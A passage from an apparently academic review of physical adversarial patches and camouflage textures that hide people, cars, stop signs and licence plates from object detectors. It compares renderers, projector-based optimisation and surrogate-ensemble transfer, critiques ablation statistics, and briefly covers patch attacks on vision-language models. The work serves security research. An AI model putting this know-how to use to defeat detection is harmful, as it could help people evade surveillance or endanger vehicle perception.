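Another version used thin-plate splines to simulate crumpled fabric during optimisation. This method moves a few points of an image and bends the rest smoothly to follow them. The resulting patch did worse than the standard one on posters. That alone would be unsurprising, since a flat poster has none of the folds the patch was optimised for.

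But the spline version also did worse than the standard pattern on clothing, where the warping should have helped. Wu and colleagues printed eight shirt designs and photographed a person in each at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances, for a total of 360 photographs including controls. Shirts with the standard YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time.

The group attributed the spline patch's weakness to the difficulty of optimising with such complicated transformations, because the patch was also weaker in digital tests. Poor realism could also have contributed, since a spline stretches a pattern but leaves all of it visible, whereas a real fold can hide part of it. Longer runs with larger batches would help separate the two explanations. If the patch then caught up on artificially warped images but not on shirts, the problem would be unrealistic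 warping.

Shirts and posters also differed in how well they fooled FCOS, a detector that was not used to optimise any of the patches. It was the easiest detector to fool with posters but quite robust to shirts. FCOS estimates how close each pixel is to the centre of an object, and Wu and colleagues suspected that a poster in front of the body interfered with this estimate. The control posters did not fool FCOS, so occlusion alone can't explain the result. Wu and colleagues suggested that FCOS was more robust to shirts because they looked more like the clothing in its training images.

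The group considered three possible reasons why printed patches were weaker than digital ones: camera effects such as pixelation and compression, artificial edges around a pasted patch that might help a digital attack, and differences in appearance between a digital patch and a large print. Because the paper dolls described earlier did only slightly better than the posters, the group attributed most of the loss to camera effects.

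The experiment suggests that changes in pose and outdoor lighting are unlikely to be the main cause, but it does not fully separate the camera's effect from the printer's. Biton and colleagues found large colour differences even with an industrial printer, so prints that look faithful to a person may not be faithful enough for a detector. A useful control would be to print a digitally patched photograph as one image. This would keep the pasted edges and use the same printer and camera, so any difference from the paper dolls would come from how the patch was attached.

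### The Distant Image Converter

Earlier attacks simulated distance only by shrinking the pattern. For Full Distance Attack, Cheng and colleagues modelled the imaging process in much more detail. Their Distant Image Converter takes a picture of a nearby object and calculates, in three steps, how it would look from further away.

The first step is haze. If $I$ is the object's colour, $S$ the colour of the sky near the horizon and $d$ the distance, the new colour is

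$$I_d = I e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}).$$

The number $\beta$ describes how strongly air molecules, moisture and dust scatter light. Suppose $e^{-\beta d}$ is 0.9 and the sky's brightness is 0.8. The brightness of a black stripe then rises from 0 to 0.08 and that of a white stripe falls from 1 to 0.98, so the contrast between them drops by a tenth.

The second step models the lens and sensor with two blurs. The first averages over a small circle, like the filter in front of a camera's sensor that is there to prevent false stripes. The second averages over a square, because each sensor element collects light from a square area. This second blur also shrinks the image by moving across it in steps. To shrink a pattern from 200 pixels tall to 20, it moves 10 pixels at a time.

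The blur applied to the stored pattern has to widen with distance, because a camera's blur stays the same size on the sensor while the object's image gets smaller. In the example, a blur 1.5 sensor pixels wide covers 15 pixels of the stored pattern. Blurring has to come before shrinking, because shrinking the unblurred pattern would produce the false stripes.

The third step simulates the camera's software with eight filters: brightness, saturation, sharpening, exposure, contrast, highlights and shadows, vibrance, and colour temperature. Sharpening, for example, adds light and dark bands along edges.

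The converter has 15 fitted parameters: five for the air, two for the blurs and one for each filter, although two of the filters use more than one number. To fit them, Cheng and colleagues printed 45 images of random colours and photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres over five days. They then adjusted the parameters until the converter's output matched the photographs as closely as possible.

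On nine other printed images, the converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from simple shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16. Separate neural networks trained for each distance also became inaccurate at long range. With so few photographs, a small model based on known physics worked better than flexible networks that had to learn everything from the data.

Removing the filters, then the blurs, then the haze raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. The contribution from haze is surprising because, in air clear enough to see for 20 km, $\beta$ is about 0.0002 per metre, so 40 metres of air removes less than 1% of the contrast. Even at 2 km visibility, the loss is less than 8%. The fitted haze may therefore also account for other effects, such as stray light in the lens.

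During the attack, the program puts the patch on a photograph of a nearby pedestrian, cuts the person out, makes the cutout look as it would from a chosen distance and pastes it onto a random background. It still uses EOT, randomly varying the haze, sky colour and camera parameters. But these variations are centred on a model fitted to real photographs, unlike the stronger noise that made Adv-Tshirt worse.

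This simulation raised the printed patch's success rate from 22% to 65%, and the techniques for balancing near and far views then raised it to 74%. The complete attack also achieved 68% and 72% with two phones not used in the main test, so it does not depend closely on one camera. T-SEA, which does not model distance in this way, reached 42% when the group reproduced it under comparable conditions. A better training recipe can therefore achieve part of the gain without such a converter.

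Digital tests with the converter predicted the physical results fairly well. The complete attack scored almost the same in both, and Adv-Tshirt scored 28% digitally and 22% in print. However, the group measured the effect of each part of the converter only on image error, so it is not known whether the blurs, the filters or the haze strengthened the attack most.

### Flat placement with perspective

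The simplest renderers paste a patch onto the image as a rectangle. When photographed from the side, however, a flat rectangular patch appears as an irregular four-sided shape, with the far edge shorter than the near one. A homography, the transformation that maps one view of a plane to another, reproduces this shape exactly if the positions of the four corners in the image are known.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy used homographies to place a printed rim around a licence plate, in an attack on a system that detects plates and reads their text. They labelled the plate's corners by hand in 300 photographs. In digital tests, the full method reduced the number of correctly read plates by 72.5%.

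They then repeated the optimisation without perspective, without the TV penalty, and without either. Removing perspective increased the number of correct readings by 107% compared with the full method, and removing the TV penalty increased it by 98.7%. Both increases start from a low number, because the full method reduced correct readings by 72.5% relative to plates without a rim. That reduction was about 43% without perspective and about 45% without the TV penalty.

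Removing both perspective and TV was slightly better than removing TV alone, so perspective helped only in combination with the smoothness penalty. Without TV, the gap between training and validation loss widened, which suggests that the pattern was overfitting. The penalty seems to have been necessary for the harder simulation to produce shapes that worked beyond the 240 training images. Each version was run only once, and the test images used the same homography method as the full optimisation, which may favour that version.

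The simulation of light was much simpler and only darkened the rim by a random factor. As printed, the formula multiplies the rim's colours by at most 0.2, which would make it almost black, so the researchers probably meant to darken it by at most 20%. In real photographs, the rim reduced correct readings by 60% in full sunlight but increased them by 35% at night with a camera flash. Licence plates reflect a flash straight back to the camera but the paper rim does not, and uniform darkening cannot reproduce that contrast. Kalidasu and Ganapathy also suspect that their loss, which encouraged the detector to draw its box around the whole rim, helped the system find the plate.

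### Renderers for people and vehicles

Optimising a texture for a car or a person requires a 3D renderer, because different parts of the surface face the camera at different angles. The renderer must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass from the image back to the texture. *VFACamou* uses one for clothing, rendering a person from all sides and at four sizes. It also estimates the direction and colour of the light from the background photograph. In a digital test, the attack succeeded in 93.02% of cases with multi-scale training and 58.96% without it. The wider range of sizes clearly helped, though the four sizes, from 0.3 to 0.45 of the original, cover only a small range of distances.

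The earliest attacks on vehicles used non-differentiable simulators, so they had no exact gradient for the texture. Later ones used a plain mesh renderer, which is differentiable and gets the shape and viewing angle right but has only its own simple light source. Suryanto and colleagues rendered textures from two of these later attacks, FCA and DAS, in a full game engine. An ordinary car had an AP of 99.57 on YOLOv3. FCA lowered this to 52.05 in its own renderer but only to 92.28 in the engine. The corresponding figures for DAS were 88.55 and 96.09. Reflections on the car's metallic surface, which the plain renderer had not simulated, hid much of both patterns.

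DTA and ACTIVE use learned renderers, which are neural networks that take an image of the car and predict how the surrounding light would change a new texture. In the full engine, FCA kept about 15% of its effect, measured against the ordinary car, while DTA kept about 70% and ACTIVE about 94%. The learned renderers had an advantage in this test, however, because their training images came from the same simulator.

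Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, combined a plain renderer with a learned one. The plain renderer wraps the texture around the car through a UV map. A network then produces two maps of the lighting from an image of the same car in white. The program multiplies the rendered colours by one map and adds the other:

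$$x_{\text{ren}} = x_{\text{plain}} \odot E_1 + E_2,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Multiplication can darken an area in shadow, and addition can put a reflection or fog on top. The haze formula has the same structure, with $e^{-\beta d}$ as the multiplier and the sky colour as the addition. To train the network, the group rendered cars of different colours in the same places and made it predict their appearance.

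They also corrected a problem with the gradients. The original renderer read only some points of the UV map and left many others as random noise. The new one reads every point and distributes its colour over the surface. An ablation separates the effects of the two improvements. The figures are AP for the car, in per cent, and an ordinary car averages 75.1.

| Renderer | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Average of six detectors |
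|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Plain with learned lighting | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Learned lighting and every texture point | 1.0 | 8.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the lighting. Varying the weather during optimisation also lowered average AP, from 23.3 with a single kind of weather to 17.0 with 16 combinations of sun height and fog. An improved set with fewer images lowered it to 8.2. This set changed the sun angles, varied the camera positions and replaced glossy car paint with the sticker material that the group used in its physical tests. It is unclear which of these changes helped most.

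The final texture had an AP of 8.4 in 16 kinds of simulated weather not used during optimisation, almost the same as in the weather that was used. Simulating a wider range of conditions did not weaken this attack, unlike the stronger noise in Adv-Tshirt or the thin-plate splines. The added conditions were realistic renderings, and the texture covered the whole car, which gave the optimiser a larger area to adapt to them.

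Randomly changing the finished image's scale, position, brightness and contrast added little once the renderer was this detailed. Leaving these changes out raised average AP only from 8.2 to 9.5. In ACTIVE's ablation, similar changes had lowered AP by about 21 points, both with and without the better texture projection. The renderer may already have supplied much of the variation they normally provide, but an attack with an AP below 10 also has little room to improve.

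The results in real photographs were much weaker. Zhou and colleagues covered 1:12 scale model cars with printed textures and took 576 photographs of each design in sunlight, shadow and dim light. The average AP was 92.4 for an ordinary model car, 49.7 for ACTIVE's texture and 44.8 for their own. Their advantage over ACTIVE shrank from about 14 points in simulation to 5. Better rendering had made the images used in optimisation closely match the game engine's, but the engine still did not accurately reproduce real photographs of printed textures.

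Results vary widely even between tests with scale models. Suryanto and colleagues reported an AP of 8.75 on YOLOv3 for their 1:10 model with ACTIVE's texture, while Zhou and colleagues measured 42.7 for ACTIVE on the same detector. The two tests used different printing, cars and lighting.

### Fitting simulated changes to measurements

A researcher can also measure a physical change and look for the digital transformation that best reproduces it. Schack and colleagues did this indoors with existing patches, a fixed arrangement of objects, a light sensor and a lamp with adjustable colour. They compared photographs taken under each condition with digitally altered images.

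Rotation was fairly easy to reproduce. Both printed and digital patches remained effective when tilted up to about 40 degrees towards or away from the camera, but lost their effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in the image plane. The digital patch was stronger throughout.

Lighting was much harder to simulate. With the camera's exposure time fixed, the printed patch lost its effect in bright light, once parts of the image had reached the sensor's maximum, whereas the digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. To simulate coloured light, the group trained a small neural network to find the digital colour settings that best matched each photograph. In one example, the detector's mean AP was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the matched digital image, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness.

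A likely reason is that a coloured lamp affects each surface differently. Under red light, a blue area turns almost black and a white one turns red, whereas a digital hue change shifts every colour around the colour wheel by the same amount. The lamp also lights some parts of the scene more than others. Fitting a transformation's settings cannot reproduce these effects if the transformation has the wrong form. Schack and colleagues measured how accurate the simulation was but did not optimise new patches with the fitted settings, so their experiment does not show how much a more accurate simulation would strengthen an attack.

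### Optimising on real camera images

Biton and colleagues avoided most of the simulation by optimising the pattern in the real scene. Their method, PAPLA, projects the current pattern onto the object, photographs the result, runs the detector on the photograph and updates the pattern. Each photograph therefore includes the effects of the projector's colours, the surface, the room light and the camera's processing. There is no gradient for the path from projector to camera, so the update presumably treats a change in the photographed patch as the same change in the projected one.

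In tests on YOLOv3, the projected patterns were much more effective than stickers with digitally optimised patterns:

| Object | Confidence with printed sticker | Confidence with PAPLA |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 |

This comparison changes two things, because PAPLA both optimises the pattern in the real scene and displays it with a projector. A projector adds light to the object and its surroundings, and the photographs with projected patterns differed from the clean scene about four times as much as those with stickers. The experiment also needed to test a digitally optimised pattern and a random pattern, both shown by the projector. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the gain came from optimising the pattern in the real scene.

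PAPLA's effectiveness varied with surface colour and distance. On cups that differed only in colour, the attack removed all of the detector's confidence when the surface was white, light grey or yellow, but only 45% when it was blue. For the model car, the median reduction in confidence rose from less than 1% at half a metre to 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, the detector missed the car even without a pattern, so PAPLA worked best near the distance at which detection failed anyway.

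Outdoors, PAPLA stopped YOLOv4 from detecting a parked car and lowered the confidence for a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. However, the scores fluctuated during the run because the scene kept changing. The method needs a stationary object with a suitable surface.

PAPLA's main experiments also vary the viewpoint very little. Average confidence across the four objects in the table was 0.14 with one lens of a stereo camera, but 0.44 when the researchers took the higher score from its two lenses. Taking the higher of two scores raises the average somewhat in any case, but such a large increase suggests that a pattern closely fitted to one real view can be much weaker from a few centimetres to the side.

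## Choices that carry an attack over to other detectors

A pattern can overfit to one detector, just as it can to one camera view. When Huang and colleagues ran the 2019 recipe with YOLOv3-tiny as the surrogate, the patch lowered that detector's AP to 1.39, but seven other detectors still averaged 61.83. The same seven averaged 73.11 with a plain grey patch, so most of the optimisation's effect was specific to YOLOv3-tiny.

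### Optimising a patch as a form of training

Huang and colleagues explain a patch's failure on an unfamiliar detector as overfitting, like a network's failure on unfamiliar images. Training a network adjusts its weights to suit the training images. In a patch attack, the photographs and the surrogate detector together are the training data, and the optimiser adjusts the pattern to suit them.

The analogy brings with it a standard bound from learning theory. With probability at least $1-\sigma$,

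$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log(1/\sigma)}{N}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the training data, $R$ is the expected loss on new data, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $c$ measures how flexible the fitted object is. More examples or a less flexible pattern should therefore narrow the gap.

Photographs and detectors are separate sources of variation in an attack's loss, so having many of one can't make up for having too few of the other. As a rough model, suppose the loss has variance $v_x$ across photographs and $v_f$ across detectors. Its average over $n_x$ photographs and $n_f$ detectors then has a variance of about $v_x/n_x + v_f/n_f$. Huang and colleagues used 614 photographs and one detector, so the first term is almost zero and the second is the full $v_f$.

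Surrogates are not independent samples. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops the analogy between surrogates and samples mathematically for image classifiers, and its bound includes a term that grows with the dependence between surrogates. If the losses of four surrogates have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging them is only as informative as averaging about 1.2 independent ones ($4/(1 + 3 \times 0.8)$). The paper's main theorem also assumes that the target comes from the same population of models as the surrogates, although the paper describes an extension. That assumption is doubtful when the surrogates are all versions of YOLO and the target is a transformer.

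In experiments with small classifiers, Yao and colleagues found that adding models to the attack, up to 18, kept raising its success against a separate, larger network. This seems to support the practical advice from the analogy, at least for classifiers.

### T-SEA's three components

T-SEA tries to get this variety from a single surrogate. Its constrained augmentation varies the photographs with flips, small rotations, mild cropping and slight colour changes, avoiding any that would look unnatural.

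ShakeDrop varies the detector. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$. ShakeDrop changes the size of the correction at random:

$$z' = z + (\beta + \alpha - \beta\alpha)\,F(z).$$

Here $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. If $\beta = 1$, the factor is 1 and the block works normally. If $\beta = 0$, the factor is $\alpha$, so the correction is scaled by a random amount between zero and double. Each optimisation step therefore uses a slightly different detector. These variants are only a substitute for new detectors, since they all share the same trained weights.

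Patch cutout limits the pattern's flexibility. It has a 0.9 probability of hiding part of the patch under a mid-grey square, so the attack can't depend on any one area. The square is apparently 40% as wide as the patch.

Huang and colleagues added each component separately, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate, and then combined all three:

| Recipe, as labelled | AP on YOLOv5 | Average AP on seven other detectors |
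|---|---|---|
| Enhanced baseline | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| With augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| With patch cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Augmentation alone weakens the attack on the surrogate detector but strengthens it on other detectors, as regularisation usually does. Cutout is the most useful single component for both the surrogate and other detectors.

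The first row repeats the paper's figures for the original 2019 recipe, and the last row matches the full T-SEA, so some of the gains attributed to the three components may have come from the new schedule and patch scale.

The components' effects on the surrogate's AP are consistent with this suspicion. Separately, they change it by +5.08, −0.85 and −6.59 points, which add up to a drop of 2.36, yet together they lower it by 12.02. The components may simply work well together, but an unlisted change to the recipe in the last row could also explain the larger drop.

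With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, where the paper lists the enhanced baseline separately, the components account for about 27% of the total black-box improvement. If the share were the same with YOLOv5, they would account for about 8 of the 29 points. This is only a guess, and running the enhanced baseline on YOLOv5 would give the actual figure. The ranking of the three components is more reliable, provided the three middle rows use the same recipe.

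T-SEA seems to specifically improve transfer between detectors. On security-camera footage, its YOLOv5 patch was no better than the 2019 patch against YOLOv5 (38.71 against 38.07), but it lowered the average AP of the other detectors to 19.91, compared with 34.08 for the 2019 patch.

Later tests of T-SEA were less favourable. *AdvSerial* tested its released YOLOv2 pattern on rendered people seen from roadside cameras, and small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still found 95% to 98% of them. The pattern also hid people from YOLOv2 in only 46% of cases, fewer than the 2019 patch (53%), so the newer detectors are not the only explanation. AP can also make transfer look better than it is. Cao and colleagues show images in which a T-SEA patch reduced AP to almost zero although the detector still drew a box on every person.

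### Choosing a single surrogate

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the training recipe. These are Huang and colleagues' average black-box results for eight surrogates:

| Surrogate | 2019 recipe | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| SSD | 51.61 | 19.29 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.90 | 42.35 |
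| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83 | 47.93 |

The old recipe with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate transfers much better than the full T-SEA with YOLOv3-tiny. Each average excludes its own surrogate, so the averages cover slightly different sets of detectors, but that can hardly explain a range from 9 to 48.

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, optimised ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. Within a family of detectors, larger networks usually produced patches that transferred better, which is consistent with the poor results of the two tiny models. Patches from YOLO-NAS and the transformer-based RT-DETR transferred poorly.

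Overfitting does not explain all of this. An overfitted patch should be strongest on its own surrogate, but patches from most other families weakened YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did. The optimisation on YOLO-NAS probably worked badly, perhaps because Bayer and colleagues used the same learning rate and 100 epochs for every detector.

A patch also does not seem to depend on one exact set of weights. Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 from scratch and tested the patch they had optimised on the original network. It lowered the AP of the retrained network to 7.5 and that of the original to 10.7. The two networks share a design and training data, so the patch presumably exploits something that this combination produces in each training run.

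Studies contradict one another on which types of detector transfer to which. Wu and colleagues found that YOLO patches worked well on Faster R-CNN and that Faster R-CNN patches worked less well on YOLO. Huang and colleagues' results for the 2019 recipe show the opposite pattern, since the Faster R-CNN patch left the YOLO detectors with an AP between 15 and 30, while the YOLO patches left Faster R-CNN with an AP between 39 and 57.

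In *AdvSerial*, patches from Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded on YOLO detectors in about 74% of cases, whereas Bayer and colleagues found that RT-DETR patches transferred poorly. YOLO patches succeeded on Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases. Elsewhere the paper reports a 79% success rate for its YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

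*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target in the neighbouring field of deepfake detection. Transfer improved when the two shared a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) or training data. Which of these mattered most depended on the attack, which may explain why simple rules fail.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the target detector. The clothing patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* lowered AP by about 0.37 on average across YOLO versions, but by only 0.18 on the large YOLOv9e. Black-box results on one or two targets can therefore be misleading.

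### Using several surrogates

If a single surrogate is too small a sample, the obvious remedy is to add more. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding up the losses of two or three detectors. Their results, as AP, were mixed:

| Patch optimised on | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
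| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained Faster R-CNN | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

The patch optimised on YOLOv2 alone was the strongest on all three detectors. It beat the patch optimised on two surrogates even on those surrogates, so overfitting cannot explain the difference. The joint optimisation evidently missed a better pattern. Except on YOLOv2, the two-surrogate patch scored almost the same as the Faster R-CNN patch, which suggests that the Faster R-CNN loss dominated the combined loss. The ensembles did better when Wu and colleagues used other sets of photographs and tested only on Faster R-CNN models.

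Liu and colleagues chose their surrogates by comparing gradients. For detectors $a$ and $b$, they compute the cosine similarity

$$S(a,b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert},$$

averaged over a sample of images. A value of 1 means that both detectors would change the texture in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. The gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 2)$ from the earlier example have a similarity of −0.45. The selection starts with the least similar pair. It then looks up each remaining candidate's highest similarity to any detector already chosen, and adds the candidate for which this number is lowest. The procedure chose YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

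Liu and colleagues found that attacks optimised on Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have very similar designs, transferred far worse than attacks optimised on pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Success rose as they went from two surrogates to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added very little because the others already covered its gradients. They show these comparisons only in a chart. Their conclusion that similar surrogates are a waste of effort is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that adding a similar surrogate is worse than using one detector alone.

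The finished attack did better on other detectors than on its surrogates, both in simulation and when printed. With printed textures on a 1:18 model car, it succeeded in 65.71% of cases on the surrogates, 72.76% on other convolutional detectors and 70.63% on other transformer-based ones. The selection method may explain this odd result. It picks the most unusual detectors in the pool as surrogates and leaves the rest for testing, so every test detector is fairly similar to at least one surrogate. A detector from outside the pool could be harder to fool.

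Using dissimilar surrogates does not guarantee that an attack transfers well. When Liu and colleagues gave TACO, an earlier multi-surrogate attack, a more varied set of detectors, it transferred worse than HTCA, which uses only one surrogate. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, although the two attacks also differ in other ways. A good single surrogate also needs gradients similar to those of its targets. Swin-T worked better than YOLOv3 against convolutional detectors, and its gradients were more similar to theirs. The ideal surrogates therefore resemble the likely targets but differ from one another.

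Two other parts of the method are meant to help the attack transfer. The first is a loss that weakens and evens out the activations inside each detector. Removing it lowered success by 13 points on convolutional detectors, 15 on transformers and 19 on the surrogates, so the loss strengthened the attack in general, not just its transfer. The second hides random blocks of the texture, much like T-SEA's cutout, and added 6 to 7 points in every group.

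AdvAD, the attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. Its designers also tried other combinations. The figures are mean AP on COCO, with an asterisk where the detector was not a surrogate:

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87* | 21.00 |
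| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15* | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08* |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

YOLOv5 performed worse under a patch optimised without it (28.15) than under the patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD (33.09). As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, optimising a patch on a detector did not guarantee a strong attack on that detector.

Only SSD is a fair test of AdvAD's transfer. On SSD, AdvAD reached 32.08, compared with 37.47 for the 2019 patch and 40.06 for T-SEA, both optimised on YOLOv5 alone. AdvAD's extra surrogate may well have helped, but the methods' loss functions also differ. T-SEA's advantage over the 2019 patch does not appear on any of the three detectors in this comparison.

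AdvAD adjusts each surrogate's weight during the run by subtracting a small multiple of that surrogate's loss. For example, if two surrogates have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 2 and 1, a multiple of 0.1 changes their weights to 0.3 and 0.4, or 43% and 57% after rescaling. This reduces the influence of the detector that is harder to fool, whereas Liu and colleagues give such detectors more influence. Under AdvAD's rule, the hardest surrogate could eventually have almost no influence, although the rule's measured effect was tiny.

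### What the patterns look like for different victims

The detector a patch came from is often recognisable from the patch's pattern. Bayer and colleagues passed their 280 patches through an image classifier and compared the classifier's internal features. Patches from the same detector family formed clusters, and the clusters furthest from the centre, from RT-DETR and a small YOLOv8, contained weak patches. Colours were less distinctive, because patches from all the detectors had similar colour distributions with many values at the extremes.

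Looking like an adversarial patch does not make an image as effective as one. The crop of a Seurat painting that Wu and colleagues used as a control resembles their YOLOv2 patch, but in digital tests it left YOLOv2 with an AP of 43.4, close to the 48.0 for a plain grey patch. On Faster R-CNN, it was slightly less effective than the grey patch.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* extends the comparison to vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and return a person's position as text. Patches optimised on detectors contained fine, high-contrast patterns, while those optimised on vision-language models contained shapes resembling writing. These shapes may have appeared because vision-language models are trained to read text in images and so respond to it. However, the vision-language models received images of 448 × 448 pixels and the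 detectors 640 × 640, and the lower resolution could also have made the patterns coarser.

The researchers counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a grey patch. Success rates ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% on six detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% on five vision-language models. The two most vulnerable vision-language models start each box with a special marker, and the attack can suppress it so that no box appears. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always returned a box, which the attack could only move. Success rates on these three were 9.2% to 20.1%.

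All these tests were digital. Each patch was tested only on the model used to optimise it, so the results do not show whether a patch made for a detector would fool a vision-language model. The test photographs give slight evidence that it might not. In 41 of them, people wear adversarial shirts that target older detectors, and each of the eleven models found the wearer in at least 95% of these photographs when no patch was added.

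## How ablations show which choice mattered

A published attack usually combines several new components, such as a loss, a renderer and a way of storing the pattern. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component and measure the difference.

### One change at a time, or every combination

Most ablations change one component at a time. A researcher can add each component to the baseline separately or remove each one from the finished method, and the two approaches can give different results. Suppose a baseline attack succeeds in 50% of trials. Components A and B correct the same fault, so the attack succeeds in 70% of trials with A, B or both. Adding either one to the baseline raises the success rate by 20 points, but removing either one from the full method leaves the rate at 70%. Someone who tested only removals would conclude that neither component matters.

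A factorial ablation tests every combination. For two components, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0,$$

where $Y_0$ is the baseline result and the other terms are the results with A, B or both. It is zero if the separate gains simply add up, positive if the components help each other, and negative if they overlap. In the example it is −20. With three or more components, changing one at a time leaves out some of the combinations needed to separate the interactions.

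The drawback of a full factorial is the computing time. Seven on-or-off choices have 128 combinations. One patch took Bayer and colleagues three and a half hours in 2026, and at that rate, running each combination three times would occupy a graphics card for 56 days. The results would show how much each component mattered but not why.

### The eight combinations in AdvSerial

*AdvSerial* includes a full factorial ablation of three components, with three optimisation runs per combination. Texture quilting joins copies of the pattern along seams that avoid the areas the detector is most sensitive to. Pose generation renders the clothed person in different animated poses. The serial-frame loss scores eight consecutive frames together and penalises a detection more heavily when it ends a long run of misses. The table gives the mean ASR on YOLOv5 and the standard deviation across runs.

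| Components | ASR (%) | Gain over baseline | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.75 ± 0.58 | | |
| Quilting | 84.62 ± 0.45 | 1.87 | |
| Pose | 84.25 ± 0.52 | 1.50 | |
| Serial-frame loss | 85.41 ± 0.41 | 2.66 | |
| Quilting and pose | 86.35 ± 0.36 | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Quilting and serial-frame loss | 87.55 ± 0.28 | 4.80 | 4.53 |
| Pose and serial-frame loss | 86.22 ± 0.39 | 3.47 | 4.16 |
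| All three | 89.85 ± 0.15 | 7.10 | 6.03 |

The paper describes the components as synergistic and the pairs as strongly complementary. But pose and the serial-frame loss together gain 0.69 points less than their separate gains predict. Four averages go into that difference, each from three runs, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58^2 + 0.52^2 + 0.41^2 + 0.39^2}{3}} \approx 0.56.$$

The shortfall is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, and the extra 1.07 points from all three components are about 1.3. Chance could easily produce either difference, so the components might overlap slightly, help each other slightly, or do neither.

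The answer also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as the share of remaining detections that each component removes. Quilting removes 10.8% of the remaining detections, pose 8.7% and the serial-frame loss 15.4%. If those shares applied one after another, the detector would still find 11.9% of the people, but it found 10.2%. Measured as shares, the extra gain is about three standard errors. The claimed synergy has some support, but not much, because the standard errors are rough with only three runs per combination.

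The individual contributions are much better established, because a factorial ablation measures each one several times. Quilting adds 1.87, 2.10, 2.14 and 3.63 points across the four combinations of with or without pose and with or without the serial-frame loss. On average, quilting adds 2.4 points, pose 1.6 and the serial-frame loss 2.8, each with a standard error of about 0.17, whereas a single comparison between quilting and the baseline has a standard error of 0.42.

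A smaller ablation would have given a different ranking. The serial-frame loss ranks first when components are added one at a time, but quilting ranks narrowly first when they are removed one at a time, with a drop of 3.63 points against 3.50 for the next component. The drops from the three removals add up to 9.43 points, more than the 7.10 points gained by using all three components together.

*AdvSerial* interprets the drop in standard deviation, from 0.58 to 0.15, as a sign that the full method makes optimisation more stable. But if two methods were equally variable, three runs of each would give a ratio of standard deviations at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight. The standard deviations also fall surprisingly regularly, decreasing at every step when the eight combinations are sorted by ASR. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically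 off by almost half, so one would expect a few to be out of order even if the trend were real.

The serial-frame loss is meant to keep a person hidden for many frames in a row. ASR counts each frame separately, so it is also not the best measure of whether the loss works. Measuring the longest undetected run for all eight combinations would have tested this directly.

### What makes a comparison fair

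Whatever the design, the versions under comparison should differ only in the component of interest. In practice, that requires:

- Equal patch area, because covering more of a person hides more of them whatever the pattern. *AdvSerial* kept the area constant across the attacks it compared.
- Equal compute, counted in images processed and not just in steps. The serial-frame loss uses 64 images per step (eight sequences of eight frames), so a fair baseline would also process 64.
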